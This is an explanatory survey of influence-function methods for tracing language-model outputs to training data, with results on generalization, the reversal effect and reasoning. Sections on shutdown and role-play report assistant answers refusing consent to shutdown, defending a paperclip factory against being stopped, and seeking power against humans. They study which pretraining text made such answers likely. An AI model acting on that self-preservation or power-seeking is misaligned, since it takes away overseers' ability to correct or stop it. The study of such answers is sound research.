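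A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each token separately. As another shortcut, Grosse and colleagues computed influence only through the MLP weights and treated all other weights as fixed. They reasoned that MLP layers contain most of a transformer's weights and that earlier work had located factual knowledge there, but acknowledged that they would probably miss some patterns of influence. For example, a training sequence that mainly taught the model which earlier words to attend to could get too low a score.

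In the small model, the attention weights made up 25% of the weights analyzed but contributed only 14.5% of the total influence. Bao and colleagues concluded that using MLP weights alone is a reasonable compromise for large models. But leaving out attention lowered the correlation from 0.612 to 0.523, and results from a model this small are weak evidence about one with billions of weights.

### Searching the training data

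Once EK-FAC had made the inverse-Hessian-vector product cheap, the training gradients became the main expense. Grosse and colleagues tried two ways to reduce it.

One was to filter the corpus with TF-IDF, a standard search technique that ranks documents by the words they share with a query, giving more weight to rare words. In their version, a token that occurs in 100 of a million documents adds about 9.2 to a document's score, while one that occurs in half of them adds about 0.7. They kept the 10,000 highest-scoring sequences for each query and computed gradients only for those.

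The filter can bias the results. A sequence that influenced the answer without sharing its vocabulary never gets an influence score, so the method misses cases where a model generalized from text related only in meaning. The filter also complicates comparisons between queries. If two queries have different influential sequences, the model may have learned the answers from different data, or the filter may have selected different candidates.

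The other approach, query batching, leaves the candidates unfiltered. A training gradient doesn't depend on the query, so one can compute it once, compare it with many queries and discard it. The query gradients, however, must all fit in memory. Grosse and colleagues multiplied each one by the inverse curvature and stored a rank-32 approximation of the result, which is the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 layer, this reduces 16.8 million numbers to 262,144. On the model with 52 billion weights, the compressed gradients gave nearly the same scores as the full ones, and hundreds of them fit in memory.

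Query batching removes the bias toward shared words, but it requires a much larger search. Grosse and colleagues estimated that, for most queries, they would need to scan about 5 million unfiltered sequences to find ten that scored as high as the ten best filtered sequences. They scanned at least 10 million, or roughly 5 billion tokens. That was only a fraction of the pretraining corpus, so they probably missed some sequences with higher scores than any they found.

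### Storing compressed gradients

Query batching works best when all the queries are available at once, because a later query requires computing the training gradients again. Storing the gradients in full is impractical because, for a model with 8 billion weights, the gradient of one sequence takes up 16 gigabytes.

*What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (Choe, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) introduced LoGra, which compresses the training gradients so they can be stored. Earlier methods such as TRAK multiplied the full gradient by a random matrix to get a much shorter list of numbers, which roughly preserves dot products. But for a large model the random matrix itself becomes enormous. LoGra uses the same property of gradients as K-FAC. It compresses a layer's inputs and output slopes separately, then multiplies the two short lists together, so it never forms the full gradient. For a model with 8 billion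 weights and about 4,000 numbers per compressed gradient, this reduces the projection matrices from 128 terabytes to about one gigabyte.

The researchers tested LoGra on Llama3-8B-Instruct with a billion tokens of web text. They didn't have the model's training data, but assumed it included most of this text. The stored gradients took up 3.5 terabytes. LoGra then scored about 79,000 pairs of queries and training sequences per second, compared with 12 for EK-FAC. By their estimate, EK-FAC would need 11,300 GPU hours to score the whole collection for 256 queries. At LoGra's measured speeds, the scoring would take less than two hours, after about 59 hours to compute and store the gradients.

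LoGra's reported 6,500-fold speedup over EK-FAC depends partly on batch size. In that test, LoGra handled 256 queries at a time, while EK-FAC handled only four. With four queries each, LoGra was about 130 times faster. Compressing the query gradients, as Grosse and colleagues did, would let EK-FAC handle larger batches and probably narrow the gap.

LoGra was slightly less accurate than EK-FAC in tests with actual retraining on two small image classifiers and GPT-2. Using more numbers per gradient improves accuracy but requires more storage and a larger curvature matrix. Li, Le and colleagues (2026) reduced both in *LoRIF*. They noticed that LoGra spent 96% of its query time loading gradients from disk, and that a compressed gradient, arranged as a matrix, is often close to a product of two short lists of numbers. For example, one layer of GPT-2 small might have a compressed gradient of 192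 by 768, or 147,456 numbers, which LoRIF can store as 192 + 768 = 960 numbers.

The curvature matrix for those 147,456 numbers would take 87 gigabytes. LoRIF stores only the directions of highest curvature and treats all the others as flat, so only damping limits their multipliers. In the tiny layer above, storing the two largest eigenvalues would give the other two directions a multiplier of 1/0.375, or about 2.7, instead of 0.42 and 0.73. The error is small if the omitted curvature is much smaller than the damping.

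The next table gives results for GPT-2 small, including the linear datamodeling score (the test against retraining on random subsets). The times cover a batch of 487 queries.

| Method | Linear datamodeling score | Storage (GiB) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.394 | 2.1 | 20 hours |
| LoRIF, largest version | 0.343 | 511 | 287 seconds |
| LoGra, largest version | 0.312 | 575 | 211 seconds |
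| LoGra, medium version | 0.214 | 144 | 56 seconds |
| LoRIF, compact version | 0.207 | 17 | 26 seconds |
| Gradient dot product | 0.058 | 575 | 210 seconds |

EK-FAC was still the most accurate, so storing compressed gradients gains speed but loses some accuracy. Li and colleagues also ran a leave-one-out test, removing 50 examples one at a time from a set of 1,024 and using 50 pairs of training runs to average out chance. The mean Spearman correlation between estimated and actual effects was 0.40 for LoRIF and 0.36 for LoGra. These correlations are modest, but they show that the scores contain some information about single examples once enough runs have reduced the noise.

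Li and colleagues then applied LoRIF to Apertus-70B, a model with 70 billion weights, and 3.8 million examples from its fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, specialized dataset). Because retraining a model of that size many times was infeasible, they trained it for one more step on the highest-scoring examples and measured the rise in the probability of the queried output. This test comes from a related method called TrackStar. The rise was 0.39% for LoRIF and 0.18% for LoGra. This supports LoRIF's ranking over LoGra's, but the effect of a single training step is much easier to predict than that of a full retraining. Applying LoRIF to an entire pretraining corpus would still require computing a gradient for every sequence in it.

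### Tracing a fine-tuned model to its pretraining data

Grosse and colleagues analyzed pretrained models, but the assistants people use have also been fine-tuned. If fine-tuning replaces the model's output layer, for instance to turn a language model into a classifier, one can't compute a pretraining example's gradient on the final model. Bao and colleagues extended the influence formula to cover both pretraining and fine-tuning.

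They assume that fine-tuning minimizes its own loss plus a penalty, (α/2)‖θ − θₚ‖², that holds the weights near their pretrained values θₚ. The slope of this sum is zero at the fine-tuned weights. If reweighting a pretraining example shifts θₚ by Δₚ, the fine-tuned weights must shift by

Δ = α(H_f + αI)⁻¹Δₚ,

where H_f is the Hessian of the fine-tuning loss. In directions where the fine-tuning loss is nearly flat, almost all of the shift survives. In directions of high curvature, fine-tuning mostly overwrites it. The ordinary influence formula supplies Δₚ, so the score contains two inverse Hessians, one for each stage. Bao and colleagues approximate both with EK-FAC.

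The penalty is assumed for convenience, since the fine-tuning didn't include one. Bao and colleagues defend the assumption by showing that, for two pairs of models, the distance between the pretrained and fine-tuned weights was at most 8% of the length of the pretrained weight vector. That makes the assumption plausible, though a small change in weights can still produce a large change in behavior.

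They tested the scores on BLOOMZ-560m, a fine-tuned model with 560 million weights, by asking it factual questions and checking whether sentences that stated the answer ranked highly. With damping of 10⁻⁶ or less, the two-stage scores did better than single-stage influence functions, word matching and gradient dot products. With damping of 10⁻⁴, the influence functions did little better than gradient dot products. This is expected, because the formula scales every direction by nearly the same amount once damping is much larger than the curvature. Even the best scores were far from perfect at finding the sentences.

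They also searched for the Wikipedia article that most influenced a wrong answer from dolly-v2-3b, that fortune cookies originated in China. According to the article they found, the cookies are not a Chinese tradition, and a similar cookie existed in Kyoto in the 19th century. The article was clearly relevant, but it is hard to see how it would have taught the model that answer. Its relevance is also partly due to the search method, which first selected articles similar in meaning to the query.

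### Whether closer curvature gives better attribution

Each of these methods simplifies the curvature, which can reduce accuracy. Hong and colleagues measured this effect on their small digit classifiers. They moved from the exact Hessian to K-FAC one simplification at a time, recording the linear datamodeling score and the error in the inverse at each step. More accurate curvature generally gave better scores. The exact Hessian scored best or nearly best, followed in order by the Gauss-Newton Hessian, a version of that matrix that treats layers separately, EK-FAC, and K-FAC.

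The simplifications that caused the most error in the inverse weren't always the ones that did the most harm to attribution. For a network with eight layers after 1,000 passes through the data, the total error and the total loss of accuracy divided up like this:

| Simplification | Share of error in the inverse | Share of lost accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gauss-Newton instead of exact Hessian | 0.04% | 5% |
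| Treating layers separately | 8% | 47% |
| Using K-FAC's directions | 51% | 9% |
| Using K-FAC's eigenvalues | 41% | 39% |

The eigenvalue correction was well worth making because K-FAC's eigenvalues were the largest single source of error in most of the settings tested. But treating layers separately harmed attribution in this network more than its small share of the error would suggest, and EK-FAC doesn't correct that.

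The balance was different early in training. After ten passes, replacing the exact Hessian with the Gauss-Newton Hessian accounted for under 4% of the error but 72% of the lost accuracy. This is a problem for the PBRF, which is meant to justify the replacement when training has not converged. However, the early results were among the noisiest. Hong and colleagues also discarded directions of very low curvature instead of using damping, and damping would probably have made the methods' scores more alike.

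Wang and colleagues found a similar benefit on larger networks. EK-FAC gives a fixed answer that more computation can't improve. Their method, ASTRA, starts from that answer and refines it with an iterative solver like LiSSA, usually in fewer than 200 steps. It uses EK-FAC's inverse to rescale each step, so that flat directions converge about as fast as steep ones. ASTRA beat EK-FAC in almost every setting they tried, most clearly on an image classifier called ResNet-9, where the linear datamodeling score rose from 0.25 to 0.6 with scores averaged over several trained models. EK-FAC makes extra assumptions for convolutional layers, which may explain the large gain.

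Much of the improvement came from directions of low curvature. When Wang and colleagues used only the high-curvature directions, the linear datamodeling score fell. The importance of low-curvature directions also helps explain some of LiSSA's poor results, because stopping LiSSA after J steps of size α is roughly like adding 1/(αJ) to the damping. With 1,000 steps of size 0.01, that adds 0.1, which can be much larger than the curvature in the flattest directions.

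Choe and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. They argued that compression works because damping already suppresses the contribution of low-curvature directions, and on two image benchmarks LoGra did better when it kept high-curvature directions than when it kept random ones. The two findings are compatible, because high-curvature directions may be the best ones to keep when there is room for only a few, even though discarding the rest loses information. The LoRIF results fit this explanation, since accuracy rose as the compressed gradients grew.

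Some researchers leave out the curvature, which Sindlinger and colleagues write may not be as poor a choice as it seems. In *Influcoder*, Kachler, Sileo and Denis (2026) searched for 66 toxic examples among 10,000 harmless ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a plain comparison of gradients scored 0.63, while DataInf, which includes an approximate inverse Hessian, scored only 0.15, so a bad approximation of the curvature can evidently be worse than none. But the task was to find examples that resembled known toxic ones, which doesn't require predicting the effect of removing them. The gradient dot product scored only 0.058 at predicting the results of retraining GPT-2 small, which suggests that curvature matters a great deal for that task.

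A model can also learn the effects of training data directly. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*, fine-tuned a small language model on 10,000 different subsets of data and recorded how well each resulting model did on test examples. They then trained a text encoder, which turns a passage into a list of numbers, to predict which subsets would help with which examples. Across four datasets that the encoder had not seen, its average linear datamodeling score was 0.26, compared with 0.18 for LoGra, and it needed about a fiftieth of the storage. Querying the encoder requires no gradients or Hessian, but the 10,000 fine-tuning runs take a lot of computation up front.

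## What influence scores suggested about language models

A language model that produces new text may be combining phrases from its training text, or it may have learned something more general from text that looks quite different from its output. After EK-FAC made influence scores practical to compute, Grosse and colleagues read the training sequences with the highest scores to look for signs of each.

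*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* analyzed four pretrained models with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion weights. The queries included simple facts, arithmetic, code, translations and conversations in which an AI assistant talked about itself. The assistant's answers came from a fine-tuned model larger than any of the four. For these conversations, the scores therefore estimate which pretraining text makes a model more likely to give such an answer before fine-tuning. They can't explain why the assistant gave that answer.

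### Many sequences with small effects

On the scale Grosse and colleagues used, a score of 1 means adding one copy of a sequence to the training data would multiply the probability of the queried output by about 2.7. A score of 0.1 means an increase of about 11%. They plotted the highest scores for eight queries on the largest model. No sequence scored above 1, and few scored above 0.1. The outputs contained far more information than one such sequence could supply, so the researchers concluded that the model had learned them from many sequences.

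Influence was still very uneven. In the model with 22 billion weights, the top 1% of sequences accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. But in a search of 5 million sequences, the top 1% is still 50,000 sequences. The percentages may be too low, because Grosse and colleagues counted only positive scores. If many small scores are noise, leaving out the negative ones that would cancel the positive ones inflates the total.

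For most queries, the highest scores roughly followed a power law, so sequences became rarer by about the same factor each time the score doubled. Because a power law has no natural maximum and the researchers searched only part of the training data, a longer search would probably have found higher scores.

Some of the smallest model's scores were much higher and are hard to believe. For a question about a babysitter's pay, the top sequence was a passage about German politics with a score of 9.9. If that score were accurate, adding the passage to the training data once more would make the correct answer about 20,000 times as likely, so an error in the estimate is a better explanation.

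Grosse and colleagues also looked for memorization. As a check, they chose six famous passages that the assistant could complete, including part of the Gettysburg Address. The 100 most influential training sequences for each passage all contained nearly identical text. For the assistant's ordinary answers, they found no clear case of a copied sentence, even when they searched only the training text that shared the most words with the query.

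Influence scores can identify copied text, but a low score doesn't rule out copying. When the query was Tolstoy's line about happy and unhappy families, the top sequence quoted it word for word but scored only 0.009, probably because the line appears in so many places that one more copy adds almost nothing. Low scores therefore suggest that no single document was essential, but they don't show that the model generalized.

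### From shared words to shared themes

The clearest difference between small and large models came from a conversation in which a user tells the assistant that an experiment is over and asks whether it consents to being shut down. The assistant answers that it does not consent and would prefer to continue existing and learning.

For the model with 810 million weights, the top 20 sequences all shared short phrases with this exchange but had little or nothing to do with it. One was about Anglican churches in colonial America, which had grown used to "existing under their own authority". Another said that an Israeli government without a majority had no right to continue existing. For the model with 52 billion weights, the top sequence was a scene from a science fiction novel in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, seems lonely and doesn't want the crew to leave. In the next, a man dying of thirst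 in a desert encounters a snake. Neither shares many words with the exchange, but both are about a character facing abandonment or death.

Other queries gave similar results. One asked how many hair clips a girl had sold. An influential sequence for the smallest model came from a lawsuit over the clips that secured an elevator, while the top sequence for the largest model was a worked trigonometry problem. Another query was a joke answer naming Justin Bieber as prime minister of Canada. The smallest model's top 50 sequences all contained words from the joke, such as "Nickelback", while the largest model's top 50 included political satire and fake news.

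In this study, many of the sequences that influence functions found for the smallest model were only surface matches, but this was not true for the largest model. For simple facts, the top 100 sequences often contained the necessary information at every model size, so even the smallest model's lists weren't all superficial.

The examples make the lists look more relevant than they were. At least three of the largest model's top ten sequences for the shutdown query have no obvious connection to it: a fable about two-dimensional beings, a commentary on a US intelligence report about jihadists, and the story of a fraudulent truck purchase.

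The researchers had also filtered out some of the results. Because gradients add up over tokens, the researchers could divide each sequence's score among its tokens. Sequences whose influence came from very few tokens often looked irrelevant, and the researchers marked the most extreme of these as spurious. Their cutoff removes a sequence if two tokens share all the influence equally, but keeps it if three do. They did not determine whether the excluded sequences reflected errors in the calculation or real effects. If some were real, the filter hid part of the surface matching.

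For a broader check, Grosse and colleagues paid crowdworkers to describe how top sequences related to seven of the queries. The workers found most of the sequences relevant, but they had been told in the instructions that the texts may have influenced a chatbot and that some connections might be subtle. They apparently saw no randomly chosen sequences, so there is no way to tell how often they would have found a connection by chance. One worker found no connection for a text about car-shopping-style specifications, but another connected a lava flow that "inflates" to a query about price inflation.

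The trend with size also had exceptions. For the query "The first President of the United States was George Washington", four of the smallest model's top six sequences mentioned Washington, compared with two of the largest model's. The largest model's top sequence was about the television series *Doctor Who*. These lists included sequences the filter would have removed, and the largest model's scores were all below 0.015. When so many documents state the same fact, tiny errors can determine which ones rank highest.

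The change from shared words to shared themes appeared across several kinds of query, so it is unlikely to be a fluke. But nobody had measured EK-FAC's accuracy on the models that produced the most interesting lists of influential training examples.

### Languages and layers

If a large model learns ideas and not just phrases, English training text should affect its answers in other languages. Grosse and colleagues took the ten most influential English sequences for the shutdown query and for a query stating that water is made of hydrogen and oxygen. They translated both queries into Korean and Turkish, then scored the same English sequences again. The English sequences had almost no influence on the translated queries in the smallest model, but their influence grew with model size.

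This result partly reflects the same effect as the previous one. The researchers chose the ten sequences separately for each model, and the small model's sequences for the shutdown query were influential because they shared English phrases with the query. Translating the query removes those phrases. A stronger test would have given every model the same sequences, chosen for their meaning. The researchers also tested only two queries, though the pattern was the same for both.

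EK-FAC treats each layer's curvature separately, so a score is also a sum of contributions from the layers. Across 50 queries and 25,000 influential sequences, the lower, middle and upper layers of the largest model contributed about equally. Individual queries differed:

| Type of query | Layers with the most influence |
|---|---|
| Famous quotations and simple facts | Upper |
| Arithmetic, code and translation | Middle |
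| Role-play | Middle, with some in the lower and upper layers |

The researchers then ranked sequences using only a third of the layers at a time. For a query stating that inflation is often measured using the Consumer Price Index, rankings from the lower and upper layers favored text containing that phrase. The top sequence for the middle layers discussed consumer confidence, trade deficits and personal income without mentioning the index.

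These results are a good reason not to compute influence from the last layer alone, as many earlier studies did to save time. They are weaker evidence about where a model stores knowledge, because the calculation left out the attention layers and any curvature linking one layer to another.

### The effect of word order

While reading the top sequences for the query about George Washington, Grosse and colleagues noticed that a phrase like "first President of the United States" consistently came before his name. They tested whether the order mattered by writing their own training sequences. The formula can score even text the model never trained on, because it needs only the text's gradient.

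To make sure the model didn't already know the answer, they invented a fact: "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff." The query measured the probability of the name, given the words before it. They then scored many variations of the sentence:

| Training sequence | Influence on the query |
|---|---|
| Reworded, with the name after the description | Consistently high |
| Same description, without the name | Near zero |
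| Meaning changed | Reduced |
| Unrelated text | Near zero |
| Name before the description | Much lower |
| Name first, with the description removed | About the same as with the description |

In the last two rows, "Zorald Pfaff was the first President of the Republic of Astrobia" still had some influence, but removing the presidency from the sentence did not change its score. The remaining influence therefore seems to come from the name alone, which becomes slightly more likely in any context. By this estimate, the model learned nothing from the reversed sentence about who was president. A second invented fact, that "gleem" is composed of "hydrogenium and oxium", showed the same pattern.

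Influence scores for translation also depended on which language came first. For a query that translated English into Mandarin, most of the top 100 sequences put the English first. The researchers reported that swapping the two languages lowered the scores by at least a factor of ten. In the one example they printed in full, the score fell by only about a factor of four, from 0.116 to 0.030. The Mandarin text alone scored 0.020, so the mere presence of Mandarin could account for most of the score that remained after the swap.

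Grosse and colleagues suggested that word order matters because a model uses its lower layers to start processing the words it has already read and its upper layers to form its detailed prediction of the next word. On this account, the lower layers represent the presidency and the upper layers predict the name in the original sentence, while in the reversed sentence the lower layers represent the name and the upper layers predict the presidency. The layers don't share weights, so what the model learns from one order doesn't directly change its predictions in the other.

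They cautioned that the experiment tested only influence functions, and that a model might still learn to connect the two orders during training.

Other research suggests that the limitation is real. *Reversal Invariance in Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) describes the reversal curse, in which language models trained on "A is B" may fail to answer questions that require "B is A". *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) reports that models trained on controlled data could learn what it means for one relation to be the inverse of another, so the failures came mainly from word order. When the training data contained both orders, accuracy in the two directions was nearly identical.

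This agreement is some of the better evidence that influence scores can reveal something true about how language models learn, because it doesn't depend on whether a list of documents looks plausible. But it supports only a broad pattern, not the score of any particular document. It also doesn't confirm the proposed mechanism, and *Reversal Invariance in Autoregressive Language Models* traces part of the problem to the training objective instead.

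### Role-play

Two other conversations resembled the one about shutdown. In one, a user asked the assistant to think like a superintelligent agent and plan how to produce many paperclips, and its plan included defending the factory against attempts to stop production. In the other, the assistant said its goals were to gain resources and power and to defend itself against humans.

For the largest model, the most influential sequences for both queries were almost entirely articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Many of those for the first query discussed the "paperclip maximizer", a thought experiment about an AI that pursues a trivial goal regardless of the consequences. For the smallest model, one influential sequence for the paperclip query was just the word "paper" repeated hundreds of times.

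Grosse and colleagues considered three explanations for such answers. The model might be copying sentences, imitating the way AIs behave in stories and articles, or working out a plan to achieve a goal. They found no near-identical sentences in the training data, which counts against copying. They also found no influential sequences about complex plans, which they took as weak evidence against planning. Imitation was the simplest explanation that fit these findings.

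This is indeed weak evidence that the model was imitating rather than planning. The researchers acknowledged that a model could learn to plan from a huge number of examples, none of which would score highly. An article about AIs that resist shutdown would also probably make this kind of answer more likely either way, so the high scores of such articles do little to show which the model was doing. And the researchers expected their method to miss the formation of complex circuits, which a general ability to plan might well require. The results do support the narrower conclusion that writing about dangerous AI helps make such answers available to a pretrained model.

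### Facts and procedures

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) used the same method to study how models solve simple math problems. If a model retrieves answers it has seen before, documents containing those answers should score highly. If it has learned a procedure instead, documents demonstrating the procedure should score highly for every problem of that type.

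The researchers analyzed two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, trained on the same data. They scored 5 million documents, containing about 2.5 billion tokens, sampled to resemble the full pretraining data. Each model had 40 factual and 40 reasoning queries. The smaller model's reasoning queries involved two-step arithmetic, such as (7 − 4) × 7, and finding the slope of a line through two points. The larger model had the same slope problems and some linear equations. The researchers used only types of problem that a model solved at least 80% of the time, and the queried outputs included the working as well as the answer.

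To reduce noise, the researchers divided each document's score by the length of its gradient before choosing the top documents. They then searched each query's top 500 documents using keywords and a larger language model, and checked the matches by hand.

| Finding | 7 billion weights | 35 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Factual queries with the answer in the top 500 | 55% | 30% |
| Reasoning queries with the answer in the top 500 | 7.4% | 0% |
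| Slope queries with a method for finding slopes in the top 100 | 16 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

The answer appeared in the top 500 documents for 55% of factual queries, even though those are only 0.01% of the documents. Some of those documents were in Spanish or Portuguese, which fits the earlier evidence of influence across languages. Ruis and colleagues thought the larger model's figure was lower because its questions were more obscure, such as when a particular library had opened.

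The near absence of answers to the reasoning queries is weaker evidence than it looks, especially for the larger model. The researchers searched a random subset of the documents for answers. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic queries, they found documents that answered one of the steps but hadn't reached the top 500. For slopes and linear equations, they found answers to only three steps. The larger model had no arithmetic queries, so its 0% may largely reflect a lack of answers in the sample. As with Tolstoy's line, if thousands of documents contain 7 − 4 = 3, each could have a low score even if the model had memorized the sum.

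The evidence for procedures is stronger. Documents that helped with one slope problem tended to help with others, even though the numbers were different. Most pairs of factual queries showed no such correlation. To check whether similar wording explained the correlation between slope problems, the researchers repeated the analysis with queries that looked similar but required no reasoning, and mostly found no correlation. Some of the effect came from the formatting of the steps. The highly ranked documents also contained specific methods, including a JavaScript function that calculates a slope from two points.

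Ruis and colleagues also found that individual documents usually had less influence on reasoning than on factual answers, relative to the amount of information in the output. They concluded that the models drew on a broader set of documents when reasoning. But in the larger model, the top documents held a slightly larger share of the positive influence for reasoning queries than for factual ones. The researchers suspected this was noise, since the top document for the most extreme query was unrelated to that query.

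Code seemed to matter for all the math problems. Documents from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites with a lot of programming content, were about ten times as common near the top of the rankings as in the training data. But code was also overrepresented at the bottom, among the documents estimated to make the outputs less likely. This suggests that code strongly affects mathematical answers, but not that adding more of it would improve them.

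The models might instead rely on rare documents that the sample of 2.5 billion tokens was too small to include. Ruis and colleagues thought this unlikely for such simple arithmetic, and pointed out that the documents they found were clearly relevant. They also did not examine the fine-tuning data, although the queried answers came from fine-tuned versions of the models.

"Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models" suggested that developers may not need training data covering every case and could concentrate on high-quality demonstrations of procedures. This predicts how models trained on different data would behave, which the PBRF doesn't describe. The paper's retraining experiments removed documents only from fine-tuning data, so the prediction remained untested for pretraining.

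## Whether high-scoring examples are responsible for the output

When a high-scoring document contains a method for finding slopes, as in the study by Ruis and colleagues, it is tempting to conclude that the model learned the method there. The score alone doesn't establish this. Suppose the query is "The boy hurt himself", and researchers want to know how a model learned to write "himself" there and not "herself". A training sentence with a high score could be related to the query in four ways:

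- It has similar wording, such as "the boy".
- It shares a topic, such as childhood injuries.
- It has the property in question, which here is a reflexive pronoun that agrees with its subject, as in "The queen blamed herself."
- It has a causal effect, so a model retrained without it would be less likely to write "himself".

Of the four properties, only causal effect makes a sentence responsible for the output in the sense Koh and Liang had in mind. It is also the hardest to measure, so many studies check one of the other three instead. But a sentence may have mattered a great deal without having the property they check, or may have had it and made no difference because the model learned the same thing from thousands of others.

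### Word matching and retraining as yardsticks

The usual baseline for similarity in wording is BM25, a refinement of the TF-IDF ranking that Grosse and colleagues used as a filter. It gives less weight to each successive repetition of a word and penalizes long documents. BM25 uses no information about the model, so if it finds the relevant documents as well as an influence function does, the influence function's success is weak evidence that it has detected what the model learned.

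The linear datamodeling score tests influence estimates against the causal effect of changing the training data, measured by retraining the model on random subsets. For each query, researchers predict a retrained model's output by summing the influence scores of the examples in its subset. They then compute the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs across subsets, and average it over queries.

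The earlier model learns a single number from 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, and its influence scores for a query at 5 were −3, −2, −1, 0 and 6. Retraining on the subset 1, 2, 10, whose scores add up to 1, gives an output of 4.33. According to the scores, retraining on 3, 4, 10, whose scores add up to 5, should give a much better result, but the output is 5.67, which is just as far from 5. Across all ten subsets of three numbers, the correlation between predicted and actual results is 0.80. The scores had ranked the effects of single removals perfectly, so a method can rank single examples correctly and still predict their combined effects less accurately.

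This test requires retraining the model many times. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) considered it infeasible for full-scale pretraining and looked for a substitute that needed less compute.

### Passages that state a fact and passages that teach it

Chang and colleagues traced facts in a model with 8 billion weights, which they had pretrained on C4, a collection of web text. Earlier studies of models this large had searched only part of the pretraining data, but they scored all 365 million passages. Their method, TrackStar, transforms the gradient of each passage and each query in four steps:

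1. Divide the gradient for each weight by its typical size, which the optimizer recorded during training.
2. Compress the result to 65,536 numbers with a random projection.
3. Correct for curvature, using a matrix estimated from the compressed gradients of both training passages and queries.
4. Scale the result to a length of 1.

The score is the dot product of the two transformed gradients. Estimating curvature from the queries reduces the weight of directions they all share, such as those produced by a common template. Scaling keeps passages with large gradients from reaching the top of every list. It also changes what the score measures, since an ordinary influence score depends on both the size and direction of a passage's effect.

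For 5,415 facts, the researchers used another language model to judge whether any of the ten highest-ranked passages stated the fact. They also ran what they called a tail-patch test, the one-step test later used for LoRIF, on one top-ranked passage at a time.

| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average rise in probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83% |
| Text embeddings | 82.6% | 0.54% |
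| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11% |
| TrackStar without the curvature matrix | 39.3% | 1.95% |
| TrackStar without the matrix or scaling | 1.5% | 0.04% |

BM25 was better than TrackStar at finding passages that state a fact, but training on TrackStar's passages increased the model's probability of stating it more. BM25's mistakes don't fully explain this difference. In a separate test on Wikipedia sentences, training on sentences known to state the fact raised the fact's probability by 0.52%, while training on the sentences TrackStar chose raised it by 0.90%.

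The tail-patch test probably favors TrackStar, because the effect of one training step depends on the same kind of gradient that TrackStar compares. The test also measures how one more training step on a passage would change a finished model, which may differ from the passage's effect when the model first learned the fact. Chang and colleagues suggested that TrackStar found fewer supporting passages for the most common facts partly because well-learned facts have small gradients.

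Some passages that don't state the fact may still have helped the model guess it. For example, the model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, and the top passage was about a California professor also called Alemayehu. The model may have guessed the place from the name. In 62% of cases, a top passage contained at least part of the answer, which could make that answer more likely regardless of the question. Other passages were noise. For the fact that Cadillac was formed in Detroit, the top passage advertised a podcast about comics and games.

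Scores also depend heavily on the number of candidates. Chang and colleagues measured the mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 divided by the position of the first supporting sentence. Their version of TRAK scored 0.401 when each query had 300 distractors, but only 0.001 when it searched 19.6 million sentences. Success on a small set of candidates is therefore weak evidence that a method can search a pretraining corpus.

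### Training with and without a property

In November 2026, Sindlinger and colleagues published a more controlled test. They used a parser to find the training sentences with a particular grammatical property, then trained two GPT-2-type models from the same initial weights, one on the full corpus and one without those sentences. They tested whether each model preferred a correct sentence to an incorrect one. If only the model trained on the full corpus did, they inferred that it had learned the preference from the sentences removed from the other model's corpus. They also counted how many of the ten highest-scoring training sentences had the property, a measure called precision.

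They studied four grammatical properties, using training sets of 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens:

| Property | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Existential "there" | There are few cars. | There are all cars. |
| Reflexives | The boy hurt himself. | The boy hurt herself. |
| Wh-islands | Which girls ran? | Which ran girls? |
| Negative polarity items | I'm not playing anymore. | I'm playing anymore. |

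They also tested facts that link two entities, such as Warsaw and Poland. A model had to rank the right answer first under three wordings. For these tests, they used models trained on 5.6 billion tokens of Common Corpus, a collection of openly licensed text, and on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia.

The study compared TrackStar with two other ways of handling curvature. GradSim doesn't correct for curvature and only compares the directions of two gradients. K-FAC corrects for it with its usual pair of small matrices for each layer. All three methods used compressed gradients scaled to the same length. To isolate the property, the researchers subtracted each training sentence's score for the incorrect test sentence from its score for the correct one.

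The next table gives the results for the models with the most training data. Accuracy is the share of test items a model got right, and the precision shown is the highest of the three methods.

| Property | Accuracy, full corpus | Accuracy, filtered corpus | Precision | BM25's precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential "there" | 98.1% | 91.3% | 86% | Lower |
| Negative polarity items | 86.0% | 54.0% | At most 51% | Lower |
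| Wh-islands | 58.7% | 44.5% | At most 51% | About the same |
| Reflexives | 75.0% | 49.9% | 30% | 100% |
| Facts, Common Corpus | 18.8% | 15.1% | 35% | Lower |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 20.5% | 17.3% | 26% | Lower |

In most of the settings tested, sentences with the property scored higher on average than other sentences. But the lists people would read were much less reliable, except for existential "there".

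BM25 probably got a perfect result on reflexives because the task was easy for a word search, so the result is weaker evidence against influence functions than it seems. The two test sentences differ only in the pronoun, so subtracting one score from the other leaves a search for the word "himself", and almost any sentence containing that word has the property. On facts, the subtraction hurt BM25. With "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany", the word "Paris" cancels, and BM25 ranks any mention of France about as highly as a sentence naming both Paris and France. BM25 did substantially better when the researchers used only the correct sentence.

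Someone investigating a real answer often won't have a matching incorrect version. The correct sentence alone gave similar rankings for existential "there", wh-islands and facts, but it wasn't enough for reflexives and negative polarity items.

The top sentences for facts were especially indirect. With K-FAC and the Wikipedia model, 66% of them named only one of the two entities, and 19% named both. In an overlapping count, 22% were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues blamed the scaling step for the fragments, since a single name accounts for more of the gradient in a very short text.

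K-FAC had the highest precision on all four grammatical properties, TrackStar was best on facts, and GradSim was consistently the weakest. This fits Hong and colleagues' finding that more accurate curvature gives better attribution. The further correction in EK-FAC barely helped, raising average precision on the grammatical properties from 55.9% to 56.1% in a smaller comparison.

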